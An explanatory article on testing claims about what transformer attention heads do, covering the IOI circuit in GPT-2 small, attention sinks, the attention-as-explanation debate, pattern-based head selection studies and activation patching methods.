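# How to test claims about what an attention head does: activation patching, attention patterns and weight analysis

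## Attention heads and the kinds of claim made about them

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It moves information from one position in a text to another. A small transformer has about a hundred heads, and a large one has thousands. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a model's behaviour by finding out what its parts compute, have given some heads names that describe a job, such as "previous-token head", "induction head" and "name mover". Such a name implies that the head matters and that it does one particular thing, usually even on text nobody has tested, but the experiments behind the name often support much weaker claims.

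A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use for experiments, this vector has 768 entries, and the model adds a second vector for the token's position. The model then keeps one running vector at each position, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Within a layer, attention heads working in parallel carry information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The model assigns higher probabilities to tokens with higher logits.

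GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. Researchers count both from zero, so "head 9.9" means the tenth head of the tenth layer.

### How a head computes its output

In the usual description of attention, the model concatenates the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is equivalent to running each head alone, with its own output matrix, and adding the results to the residual stream. One can therefore describe what a single head does without mentioning the others.

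A head has four matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Suppose it is working at position q, and write x_q for the residual stream there. The head multiplies x_q by W_Q to get a query vector. It multiplies the stream at position q and at every earlier position by W_K to get key vectors. The score of a position k is the dot product of the query with that position's key, divided by the square root of their length d (64 in GPT-2 small):

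score(q, k) = (W_Q x_q) · (W_K x_k) / √d = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k / √d, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

The softmax function then turns scores into weights. It exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. They form the attention pattern:

A(q, k) = exp(score(q, k)) / Σ_j exp(score(q, j))

With these weights the head takes an average over positions, passes it through W_V and W_O, and adds the result to the stream at q:

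output(q) = Σ_k A(q, k) W_OV x_k, where W_OV = W_O W_V

The formulas leave out bias terms and layer normalisation, a rescaling of the stream before each layer reads it.

A small example with three tokens, "John", "went" and "to", and a residual stream of two numbers shows the arithmetic. The first number represents the presence of the name John, and the second signals that a name may come next. The stream is (2, 0) at "John", (0, 1) at "went" and (0, 2) at "to". W_QK multiplies the query's second number by the key's first, and d is 1, so the scaling has no effect. For the query at "to", "John" scores 2 × 2 = 4, and the other two positions score 2 × 0 = 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 1 and 1, which gives weights of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. W_OV keeps the first number and sets the second to zero. The head's output is therefore (1.93, 0), all of it from "John", because the first number is zero at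 the other two positions. Adding this output changes the stream at "to" from (0, 2) to (1.93, 2), so it now holds the name as well as the signal that a name may come next.

### Where a head looks and what it writes

If the same toy head had a W_OV of the opposite sign, it would still put 0.96 of its attention on "John", so the attention pattern alone could not distinguish the two heads. But the stream at "to" would become (−1.93, 2), and an unembedding matrix that gives the first number a positive weight for "John" would now lower that token's logit.

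The question of what a head does has two parts. The product W_QK, known as the QK circuit, determines how strongly one position attends to another. The product W_OV, the OV circuit, determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. Elhage and colleagues defend this separation with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with those patterns held fixed. In a model with attention layers and no MLPs, and setting layer normalisation aside, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, because the only nonlinear step is computing the attention patterns.

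The split between the QK and OV circuits is algebraically exact, but training does not necessarily keep the two independent. In *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained simplified stand-ins for an attention layer. Stand-ins that learned what to move and where to move it together were easier to interpret than those that learned the content separately. The team concludes that content and destination are likely coupled in real models. If so, someone could describe a head's QK and OV circuits correctly and still miss which content goes with which destination.

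### The indirect object task

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of finishing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a bottle to". The right continuation is "John", the indirect object. "Mary" is the subject and occurs twice. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out much of how GPT-2 small does this, and their account is still the standard reference case. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, calls IOI the most-replicated task in the circuits literature. *ObserverBench* (2026) treats the published groups of heads as known when it tests methods for predicting the effects of interventions.

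Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates and a list of 100 English first names. They measured success by the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts, this difference averaged 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

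They traced this behaviour to 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. At the second "Mary", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "Mary" and write a signal that the name has already occurred. Induction heads contribute to the same signal indirectly. An induction head, as Elhage and colleagues first described it, continues repeated sequences. Where a text contains A B and later A again, the head attends from the second A to B and raises B's logit. It can find B because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has copied information about A into the residual stream at B, and the induction head's key reads that information. Researchers call it composition when one head reads what an earlier head wrote, whether as query, key or value. In the IOI sentence the word after the first "Mary" is "went", so the induction heads attend to "went".

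The remaining steps happen at the final word, "to". S-inhibition heads, with S for subject, attend to the second "Mary", collect the duplicate signal and write it where the next heads' queries will read it. Those heads, the name movers 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0, then attend to "John" instead of "Mary" and raise the logit of "John". Eight backup name movers mostly have little effect until someone disables the regular ones. Two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "John" but lower its logit, like the toy head with its sign reversed. Later work reclassified 10.7 as a copy-suppression head, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses that label.

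### Four sentences about head 9.9

Consider four things one might say about one of these heads.

- Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small matters for the IOI task.
- Head 9.9 is a name mover.
- Its weights copy whatever name it attends to.
- It does so on all text.

The opening sentence is an involvement claim. It is true if interfering with the head changes the logit difference, and it is compatible with almost any explanation of how the head affects it. The S-inhibition heads, for example, matter for IOI because they steer the heads that supply the answer. A head could even matter because later layers rely on a constant that it adds on every prompt. The usual test is ablation, which replaces a head's contribution with zero, its average or a value from another input. The resulting drop in performance looks much the same whichever way the head matters.

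Calling head 9.9 a name mover is a role claim, meaning a claim about which function the head performs. A name mover has to attend to a name and write something that raises that name's logit, so the claim needs evidence about both attention and output. Wang and colleagues found decent evidence of both for the three name movers on IOI prompts. The heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object, and the more weight they put on a name, the more strongly their output pointed in that name's direction (the correlation was above 0.81).

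The sentence about weights is a mechanism claim, which describes how the head's parameters implement the function. In this case, the claim is that W_OV takes the representation of any name and returns a vector that favours the same name. A role claim can be true even if the mechanism claim is false. Suppose that earlier layers had already written a special vector at the position of "John", marking "John" as the likely answer, and that 9.9 only relayed it. The head would still move names on every IOI prompt, but its W_OV, given an ordinary representation of a name, would not return a vector favouring that name. A researcher who knew only the behaviour would then wrongly predict what happens on prompts where the earlier layers write no such vector. Wang and colleagues tested the name movers' OV matrices for copying, and the heads passed.

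"On all text" describes a claim's scope, the set of inputs on which the claim is supposed to hold. Every claim of the other kinds also has a scope, stated or not. The evidence for the IOI results directly covers a narrow scope of 15 sentence frames, with names one token long. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 show why this matters. They behave like textbook induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, but Wang and colleagues point out that in IOI their output serves as a pointer to where the subject first occurred. A researcher who had studied them only in IOI might reasonably have called them duplicate detectors, which would have been right for IOI but would have missed their induction behavior on other inputs. Some heads may do several unrelated jobs on different inputs, and these are called polysemantic.

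*The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, a page on the Mechanistic Validity website, distinguishes claims about a component's identity, such as "Head 9.9 is in the IOI circuit", from claims about its role, such as "Head 9.9 is a name-mover". It describes moving from the first kind of claim to the second as the field's most common silent overclaim. The page names no author or institution, so its wording of the distinction is more useful than its claim about the literature. Quirke (2026) writes in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* that studies often assign a component a role once three conditions are met: removing it does damage, its activation contains readable information about the task, and restoring that activation repairs the damage. In Quirke's tests on heads from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, heads could meet all three conditions and still fail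 to carry the supposed computation into another prompt.

### The quick workflow

Many head labels begin with a short routine in which the researcher finds heads that matter by patching, looks at where they attend, and names them. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial notebook for an interpretability software library, demonstrates this routine on IOI. The notebook is useful because it shows each step, but its author says they intend to "skimp on rigour" and look for suggestive evidence, so it would be unfair to hold it to the standard of a research paper.

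The notebook uses eight prompts, made from four sentence frames, each used twice with a different name as the answer. It first computes how much each head's output adds directly to the logit difference. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 add a lot, and 10.7 and 11.10 subtract a lot. It then uses activation patching, which replaces an internal activation in one run of the model with the one recorded in another run and measures the change in output. The two runs differ only in the second subject, "John gave" against "Mary gave", and this swap changes the average logit difference from 3.55 to −3.55. For each of the 144 heads, the notebook inserts the activation from the first run into the second and records how much of the gap closes. It then plots the attention patterns of the ten heads with the largest effects, using a single prompt. These heads fall into early, middle and late groups with recognisable patterns,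 and the groups roughly match the published circuit, except that the backup name movers are missing at this stage.

The routine aims to support role claims. Its patching step supports involvement claims, and the attention pattern adds the part of the role that concerns where a head attends. The notebook has weaker support for its claims about what the heads write. Positive and negative name movers both attend to the indirect object, and the author takes this to suggest that "they're simply copying the name attended to". But negative name movers lower that name's logit. The attention plots can't distinguish the two kinds of head, which the author identified earlier by measuring their direct effect on the logits.

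Another experiment in the notebook shows that the choice of prompts can hide the effect of a head's OV circuit. Patching only the attention pattern of 9.9 has a large effect, while patching only its value vectors (the W_V x_k in the average) has almost none. The two prompts are identical up to the second subject, and no position in GPT-2 receives information from later ones, so the value vectors at both names in the first clause are the same in both runs. Swapping them changes nothing, whatever the OV circuit does with them, so the result does not show that what 9.9 writes is unimportant. A patching effect also leaves its route uncertain. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, points out that the effect can flow through dormant or parallel pathways and does not establish that the circuit is complete.

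Wang and colleagues were far more thorough, but they still did not confirm the mechanism behind some of their claims about heads' roles. They write that they lacked the time to multiply the duplicate-token heads' QK matrices with the token embeddings to check whether these heads detect matching tokens. They also did not confirm from the parameters that the induction heads copy and compose as their name implies. The evidence for these two labels came from patching, attention patterns and the heads' behaviour on random tokens.

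## What an attention pattern shows and what it leaves out

An attention pattern gives the exact weights a head used when it averaged over positions, so it can rule out some claims about what the head did. If a head at "to" puts a weight of 0.0001 on "Mary", hardly anything from that position can have reached "to" through this head on that prompt. But a pattern only shows how a head mixed positions on particular inputs, and a claim about the head's role needs more evidence.

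### Weights and the vectors they multiply

Each position k contributes the vector W_OV x_k, multiplied by the attention weight A(q, k), to a head's output at position q. Suppose a head puts attention of 0.9 on one token and 0.1 on another. Let a token's effect be the amount its vector would raise some logit if it had all the attention. If the first token has an effect of 0.1, it adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the logit. If the second has an effect of 5, it adds 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The second token contributes more than five times as much, but it would look fainter on an attention plot because the plot shows only the weights.

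*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that in GPT-2, tokens with low attention can have value vectors with much larger norms (lengths) than tokens with high attention.

A common fix is to plot each attention weight multiplied by the length of the vector it scales, often called value-weighted attention. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) did this on 992 Wikipedia passages for BERT, an older model in which every token can attend to every other. BERT puts large attention weights on the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, and earlier researchers had been puzzled that changing those weights barely affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vectors tended to be short where its weights were high (the rank correlation was −0.69), so its contribution was small. They also found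 that BERT discounted common words by giving them shorter vectors than rare ones. An attention plot could not reveal this, because the weights showed almost no relation to word frequency.

Value-weighting only partly fixes the problem, because it accounts for a vector's length but not its direction. The toy head with its W_OV reversed has the same value-weighted pattern as the original, but it lowers the logit that the original raises. Long vectors from two positions can also cancel, or point in a direction that no later component uses.

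Neither kind of plot shows a computation spread over many heads and layers very well. A blog post, *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, describes a toy model that looks up one cell in a memory. Flipping the bit in the right cell changed the output about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for any other cell. The model was therefore reading the right cell, but for most addresses the attention at the final position barely concentrated on it.

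### Attention sinks

Softmax weights add up to one, so a head must always attend to something. Many heads are useful only on some inputs. An induction head, for example, has nothing to copy until a token repeats. On other inputs, heads in trained language models tend to put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" for this. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that, on a sample of web text, the first token received 52% of all attention and was the most attended position for 76% of head-query pairs. The GPT-2 models behave the same way.

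The first token suits this purpose because every later position can attend to it and it receives nothing from other tokens through attention, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out. Its value vectors also tend to be very short, so a head that puts all its attention there writes almost nothing. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes this as a way of limiting how much the model mixes information between positions.

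*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax makes something like this unavoidable, at least on a simple task where a model should act only when a trigger appears. Any one-layer softmax model whose error on this task approaches zero must put nearly all its attention on a fixed sink token at every position without a trigger. ReLU attention, whose weights do not have to sum to one, removes this need. A milder change adds 1 to the softmax denominator so that the weights can sum to less than one. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that this cut attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

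A dark column over the first token often means that a head is idle on that prompt. It is little evidence of what the head does when it is active, and someone who plots only a few prompts may never see the head active.

Some sinks do carry information, however. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish a sink that lets a head do nothing from one that broadcasts the same vector to many positions. The two look alike on an attention plot but differ in their value vectors. Suppose a head puts at least 1 − ε of its attention on the sink and its output has a length of at most δ. If no value vector is longer than V, the sink's own value vector v must satisfy

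‖v‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and V = 5, the limit is 0.35 / 0.95, or about 0.37. A longer vector would mean that the head is writing something. Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in DINOv2, an image model. In its early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting those vectors to zero changed little. In deeper layers, sinks had vectors of ordinary length, and removing their contribution changed the model's representations. This evidence comes from toy tasks and image models, so it doesn't show how common broadcasting is in language models. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work that found sinks carrying global information in models that process both images and text.

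Even an idle head can depend on its sink. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* found that a model's predictions became much worse when it discarded the first tokens of a long text to save memory, and recovered when the researchers restored them. Without those tokens, softmax has to spread the weight over positions with longer vectors. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may need its first token even though many of the heads that attend mostly to it look redundant.

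### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about what attention weights explain before they began naming heads in language models. The argument was mostly about text classifiers in which a recurrent network reads the text word by word and an attention layer averages the results. People often highlighted the words with the highest weights and presented them as the reason for a prediction.

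Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They first compared the weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word, and usually found only weak agreement. They then kept the rest of the model fixed and changed the weights, either by shuffling them or by searching for a very different set that gave nearly the same prediction. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but the prediction stayed at 0.01 with different weights that highlighted "was". Jain and Wallace concluded that a plot of the original weights could not be showing why the model had made its prediction.

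Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed inputs to the attention layer in order of attention weight, highest first, until the classifier changed its decision. If attention ranked importance well, a few removals should have been enough. They also ranked the inputs by gradient, meaning how sensitive the decision was to each weight. For 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on more than half of the test texts. In models without that mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. This suggests that attention did worse partly because the vector at a word's position no longer represented that word alone. The same problem affects heads in later layers of a transformer.

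In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without finding a model that would produce them. They proposed four tests:

- They fixed all weights to be equal. On two news datasets this hardly reduced performance, so the attention layer was doing little there that needed explaining.
- They retrained the model from different random starting points to see how much the weights varied anyway.
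- They gave the trained weights to a simpler model that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with these weights (on F1, a measure of accuracy) and 0.863 with equal weights.
- They trained a whole model to match the original's predictions using different weights. This was possible, but its weights were much poorer guides for the simpler model, which scored 0.700 with them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that such alternative weights exist, and that this should concern anyone who wants a single faithful explanation of a decision. They argued that attention can still provide a plausible explanation, and that the trained weights contain information about which words matter. A follow-up, *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019), added that attention has little effect on performance in text classification, so the negative results might not apply to tasks like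 translation.

The dispute was about whether attention weights explain a model's whole prediction, not whether a pattern identifies the role of one head among hundreds. Its lasting contribution was the practice of intervening on a model to check an interpretation of its attention.

### Picking heads by their pattern and then ablating them

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) applied that practice to the head types from the IOI circuit. The study used three language models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model whose MLP layers each consist of 64 separate networks, eight of which process any given token.

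Xu selected heads only by where they attended. To find heads with the name-mover pattern, Xu divided each head's attention from the final position to the indirect object by its attention to the subject, and kept the five heads with the highest ratios. For S-inhibition, Xu looked for heads that attended mainly to the subject. Xu also screened for previous-token heads and induction heads. Xu then ablated each set by replacing the heads' outputs with their averages, and compared the result with that of ablating ten random sets of the same size from the same layers.

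The table shows the change in IOI accuracy in percentage points. An answer counts as correct if the model's top prediction is the right name. Brackets show the mean and standard deviation for the random sets, when Xu reports them.

| Pattern used to pick the heads | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| S-inhibition | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |
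| Previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |

In OLMoE, heads with the name-mover pattern mattered. In Pythia, ablating heads with the same pattern slightly raised accuracy, an effect close to that of ablating random sets of heads, while ablating the previous-token heads nearly destroyed the ability. A researcher looking only at attention plots would have called both sets of late heads name movers.

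The 82-point drop is the largest effect in the table, but Xu's ten-set comparison does not cover the previous-token screen. Other results partly make up for this, since ablating the same heads did not reduce Pythia's accuracy on a task about comparing years, so the ablation had not simply broken the model. The drop still supports only the claim that these heads are involved in IOI, because previous-token heads could supply something that many different IOI mechanisms need.

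Xu argues that Pythia's late heads merely read out an answer that earlier layers have already computed. But in another of Xu's experiments, ablating the name-mover and S-inhibition heads together cut accuracy by 53 points, compared with 33 for the S-inhibition heads alone, and the model scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. Heads that seem irrelevant when ablated alone may therefore matter when other heads are ablated too.

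The choice of measure also affects how large an ablation's effect appears. Ablating the S-inhibition set in OLMoE left accuracy almost unchanged because the right name still had the higher logit, but the logit difference fell from 3.95 to 0.95.

Xu also says that GPT-2 small cannot do IOI, because it ranked the right name above the wrong one on only 57% of Xu's prompts. Wang and colleagues measured 99.3% on theirs. The two sets of prompts probably differ in a way that affects accuracy, so it is risky to compare Xu's circuits directly with the original circuit.

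### Five outcomes, and how firm they are

Xu ran the same procedure on three more tasks. In one, the model had to complete a range of years with a later year. In another, it continued sequences such as days of the week. The third, variable binding, used prompts such as "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in". Xu sorted the results for the selected sets of heads into five outcomes.

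A set of heads is a primary cause if ablating it has the largest effect for that model and task, and at least three times the effect of ablating random sets. A secondary cause, such as the S-inhibition heads in Pythia, also has at least three times the effect of random sets, and ablating it usually lowers performance by at least 10 points, but another set has a larger effect. A correlate has the expected attention pattern but little or no causal effect, because the answer is apparently already present, as Xu concludes for Pythia's name-mover set. Ablating an interferer improves performance. A result is null if it is within about one standard deviation of the random sets.

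These boundaries are loose. Pythia's name-mover set would also qualify as a null, since its +7 is only about one standard deviation from the random average. Xu lists OLMo's name-mover set as a partial secondary cause even though its effect is 1.8 times the random one. The ratios can also be misleading when the random effect is close to zero. Xu gives a ratio of 34 for the name movers in OLMoE, but their distance from the random mean, about three and a half standard deviations, is more informative.

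The only clear case of heads interfering with the correct answer comes from variable binding in Pythia. Xu picked five heads that attended to the right city, and ablating them raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five usually act as attention sinks. Xu attributes the interference to a signal the heads added from the first token, which competed with the answer. But on these prompts the heads also put 0.20 to 0.34 of their attention on the wrong city, so they may simply have been passing along information about that city.

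With sink heads excluded from the selection, removing the selected heads lowered Pythia's performance by 16 points, as expected if those heads help. The same filter failed in OLMo, where 78% of all heads count as sinks and the filter excluded some that helped with the task. Xu recommends ablating each selected head individually. In OLMo, this showed that three heads helped, one interfered and one had almost no effect.

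Random controls work badly in the earliest layers. For the sequence task in OLMo, all five selected heads were in layer 0, and ablating them lowered the score by 81 points. Ablating random sets of heads from that layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average (standard deviation 18.1). In Pythia, the random sets lowered the score by 21.0 ± 29.5 points, and individual sets ranged from a loss of 73 to a gain of 1. Many heads in these layers do basic processing of the input, so removing almost any of them can lower the score a lot. A large drop is therefore weak evidence that the selected heads have a special role.

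Xu's main conclusion is that the procedure carries over between models but the circuits do not. Xu writes that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same primary screen with a comparable effect. The results don't fully support this, because previous-token heads came first for variable binding in both OLMo (−32) and OLMoE (−38). Xu also tested only one trained copy of each model, so some of the differences could come from chance in training rather than from architecture or data. It is much safer to conclude only that heads with the same attention pattern can have very different effects on the same task.

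### Grouping heads that focus together

Researchers can also select heads by their attention patterns without deciding in advance what the heads should attend to. In a companion study, *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) recorded each head's largest attention weight on each of 2,000 inputs. Xu marked a head as focused on an input if this weight was above the head's median, and grouped heads that tended to be focused on the same inputs. To test a group, Xu set its heads' outputs to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random groups of the same size.

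The groups passed all four tests on the dense models, Pythia and OLMo, whose MLP layers have no separate experts. One pass was weak, for a group of 25 heads spread across seven layers. The clearest result came from ten heads in OLMo's first two layers. Ablating them reduced accuracy on ordinary text from 27.8% to 10.4%, while ablating random groups did no damage on average. But under the study's general protocol, the random groups could come from anywhere in the model, and the sequence task had already shown that removing heads from layer 0 can be very destructive. Part of this result may therefore reflect which layers the heads were in rather than how Xu grouped them.

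The method failed on ordinary text in OLMoE, where grouping the heads over all inputs found almost no structure that matched known head types. Xu then divided the inputs by which experts the model had used and found a group of 22 heads in one subset. The heads in that subset matched known types better than in any of ten random divisions of the inputs, so the pattern was probably not due to chance. Yet ablating these 22 heads improved the model's predictions, and more so on inputs outside the subset than inside it, so heads that focus together do not necessarily do a useful job together. The study included only one mixture-of-experts model, so the failure cannot be attributed to that architecture.

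Xu also looked at earlier stages of training. In Pythia, after about a billion tokens of training text, the heads that later became previous-token heads already had a sharp previous-token pattern, but ablating them did no harm. In OLMo, after two billion tokens, the heads that later became sink heads did not yet favour the first token, but ablating them reduced accuracy far more than ablating random heads did. Xu describes this as function appearing before the pattern. But the ablation shows only that those heads mattered at the time. They may have been doing something different from what they did at the end of training.

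## What activation patching and ablation show

Researchers ablate or patch a head to find out whether a model's answer depends on it. Both methods replace the head's output during a run and let the later layers compute from the replacement. They differ in what replacement they use, which determines how specific a claim the result can support.

### Three runs and one number

The clean prompt is the IOI sentence in which Mary gives the bottle, and its answer is "John". Changing "Mary gave" to "John gave" produces a corrupted prompt, whose answer is "Mary". The researcher runs the model once on each prompt, then runs the corrupted prompt again, replacing the head's output with its output from the clean run.

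The metric in all three runs is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scale it so that 0 means no change from the corrupted run and 1 means full restoration of the clean result:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is +4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and +1 in the patched run, recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch closed half the gap between the corrupted and clean runs.

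This does not mean that the head supplies half the answer, because a patch that only destroyed the model's ability to tell the names apart would also score above zero. It would bring the logit difference to 0, which counts as a recovery of 2/6, or 0.33. If the clean and corrupted results were +3.55 and −3.55, as in the TransformerLens notebook, it would count as 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore recommend also looking at the two answers separately. A patch that raises "John" is better evidence that the head carries the answer than one that only lowers "Mary".

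Ablation is less specific than patching. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything the head adds, including any constant that later layers rely on. Replacing the output with its average keeps the constant and removes what varies between inputs. Patching from a similar prompt also keeps everything the two prompts have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda's example is "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". An ablation can hurt the completion by removing information about the landmark, the language or the fact that the sentence is about a location. Patching from "The Louvre is in" tests only for the landmark, and patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" tests only for the language.

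### Patching in both directions

A researcher can also put the head's corrupted output into the clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. This tests whether the clean output is necessary for the model to keep producing the answer. They use the term denoising for the original direction, where the clean output goes into the corrupted run to test whether it is enough to restore the answer.

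The two can disagree completely. Suppose heads A and B feed a later component that produces the right answer. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches A alone, and patching B alone gives the same results.

| What the answer requires | Clean A into the corrupted run | Corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A and B together | No change, because B is still corrupted | Answer lost |
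| Either A or B | Answer restored | No change, because B is still clean |

When heads are patched one at a time, noising finds both heads in the AND case and neither in the OR case, while denoising does the reverse. In a transformer, a later head that depends on an earlier head's output creates something like an AND, and a name mover with a backup creates something like an OR.

A patch without an effect is therefore weak evidence that a head does not matter. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, describes the procedure correctly but says that if the output is unchanged, the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere". That inference fails in the AND case, where the patched head held half of the relevant information.

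Patching results also depend on the order of the layers. In a toy example by Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" in response to the combination. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising shows that the model needs the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising single components finds only the neuron. Restoring the neuron's clean value is enough to recover "Prize" because the clean run computed that value from the head's clean output.

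A name mover's saved output likewise depends on the earlier heads that directed its attention to "John", so a recovery close to 1 would be compatible with the head performing only the last of many steps.

### What follows from a large effect

If patching a head changes the metric a lot, the head's output carries information that differs between these two prompts and affects this metric. The result does not show what that information is.

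Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives an example in which patching shows where information is but not what the model computes from it. Patching the residual stream position by position on an IOI pair shows that the decisive information is at the second subject in the early layers and moves to the final word at around layers 7 and 8. In the published circuit, S-inhibition heads move it by passing on a signal that a name has occurred twice. But a different model could have "subject mover" heads in those layers that carry the subject's name to the final word, where later heads would copy every earlier name except that one. Patching these heads could change the answer just as much.

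A large effect also doesn't show that the head does the same thing on other prompts. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M sequences of 200 letters, all B or C, followed by 50 copies of A. They measured how strongly the model preferred "various" to "successful" as the next word. Neither word is correct, but the preference changes when the number of Bs goes from 50 to 150, and they looked for heads responsible for this change. They replaced the heads' outputs at the final position with the average outputs for sequences with the other number of Bs, in both directions. Their recovery score also penalises a patch that overshoots the target.

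Patching head 10.2 alone recovered 97% of the change when the Bs came before the Cs, but only 13% when the Cs came first. The total change was about eight times larger in the second case, at 1.97 logits against 0.24. If the patch fell short of the target in both cases, the head moved the preference by roughly 0.25 logits each time. A high recovery percentage can therefore simply mean that little else contributed to the change.

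Three other heads recovered 91% of the change when the letters alternated but scored −0.47 when all the Bs came first, so patching them left the result further from its target than not patching them. This test kept the task the same and changed only the order of the letters, which makes it milder than Quirke's, which moves an activation into a prompt that requires a different computation.

### The choice of corrupted prompt

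Patching between two prompts cannot reveal what the model does identically on both. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find heads that distinguish the two people, but it will miss a head that detects that the answer should be a country, even if the model depends heavily on that head.

IOI prompts can be corrupted in several ways, each isolating something different. The table adapts examples from Heimersheim and Nanda to the clean pattern "John and Mary … Mary".

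| Corrupted prompt | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| John and Mary … John | Which name is the indirect object, and its position |
| Mary and John … John | Which name is the indirect object, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | Whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Nearly everything specific to the names |

In the second row, the indirect object comes first in both prompts. A head that passes on only the indirect object's position would give the same output on both prompts, so patching it would have no effect.

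Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice of corruption matters for finding the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They patched one head at a time over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they changed the second subject, they missed most of the three name movers. When they changed the two names in the first clause, almost every version of the method found all three. A researcher who used only the first corruption might have concluded that two of the best-known heads in the circuit hardly mattered.

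Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring with prompts that differ only narrowly, because this makes clear what a detected head is tracking. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. The researcher then patches corrupted activations into every component outside the circuit and checks whether the model still gives the right answers.

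### Patching one part of a head

Patching a head's whole output combines two possible effects, because the head may have attended to a different position or read different information from the same position. A researcher can separate them by patching only the attention pattern or only the value vectors. If only the pattern matters, the researcher can narrow the claim from "this head is involved" to "where this head attends is involved".

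Patching queries and keys separately can show which of them changes a head's attention. In the IOI pair, the keys and values at both names in the first clause are the same in both runs. If a name mover shifts its attention from one of these names to the other, its query must be the cause. This fits the published role of the S-inhibition heads.

Li and colleagues split the effects of some attention heads this way. The scores in the table measure how well each partial patch reproduced the change in preference, where 1 is a perfect match.

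| Order of the letters | Heads | Pattern only | Values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 10.2 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| All Cs first | 19.6, 20.2, 13.5 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Alternating | 17.3, 10.2, 15.10 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Random | 17.3, 14.7, 19.14 | 0.18 | 0.85 |

For three of the four orders, the content the heads picked up mattered much more than where they attended, so an attention plot would have shown little of what these heads contributed. When the Cs came first, both mattered.

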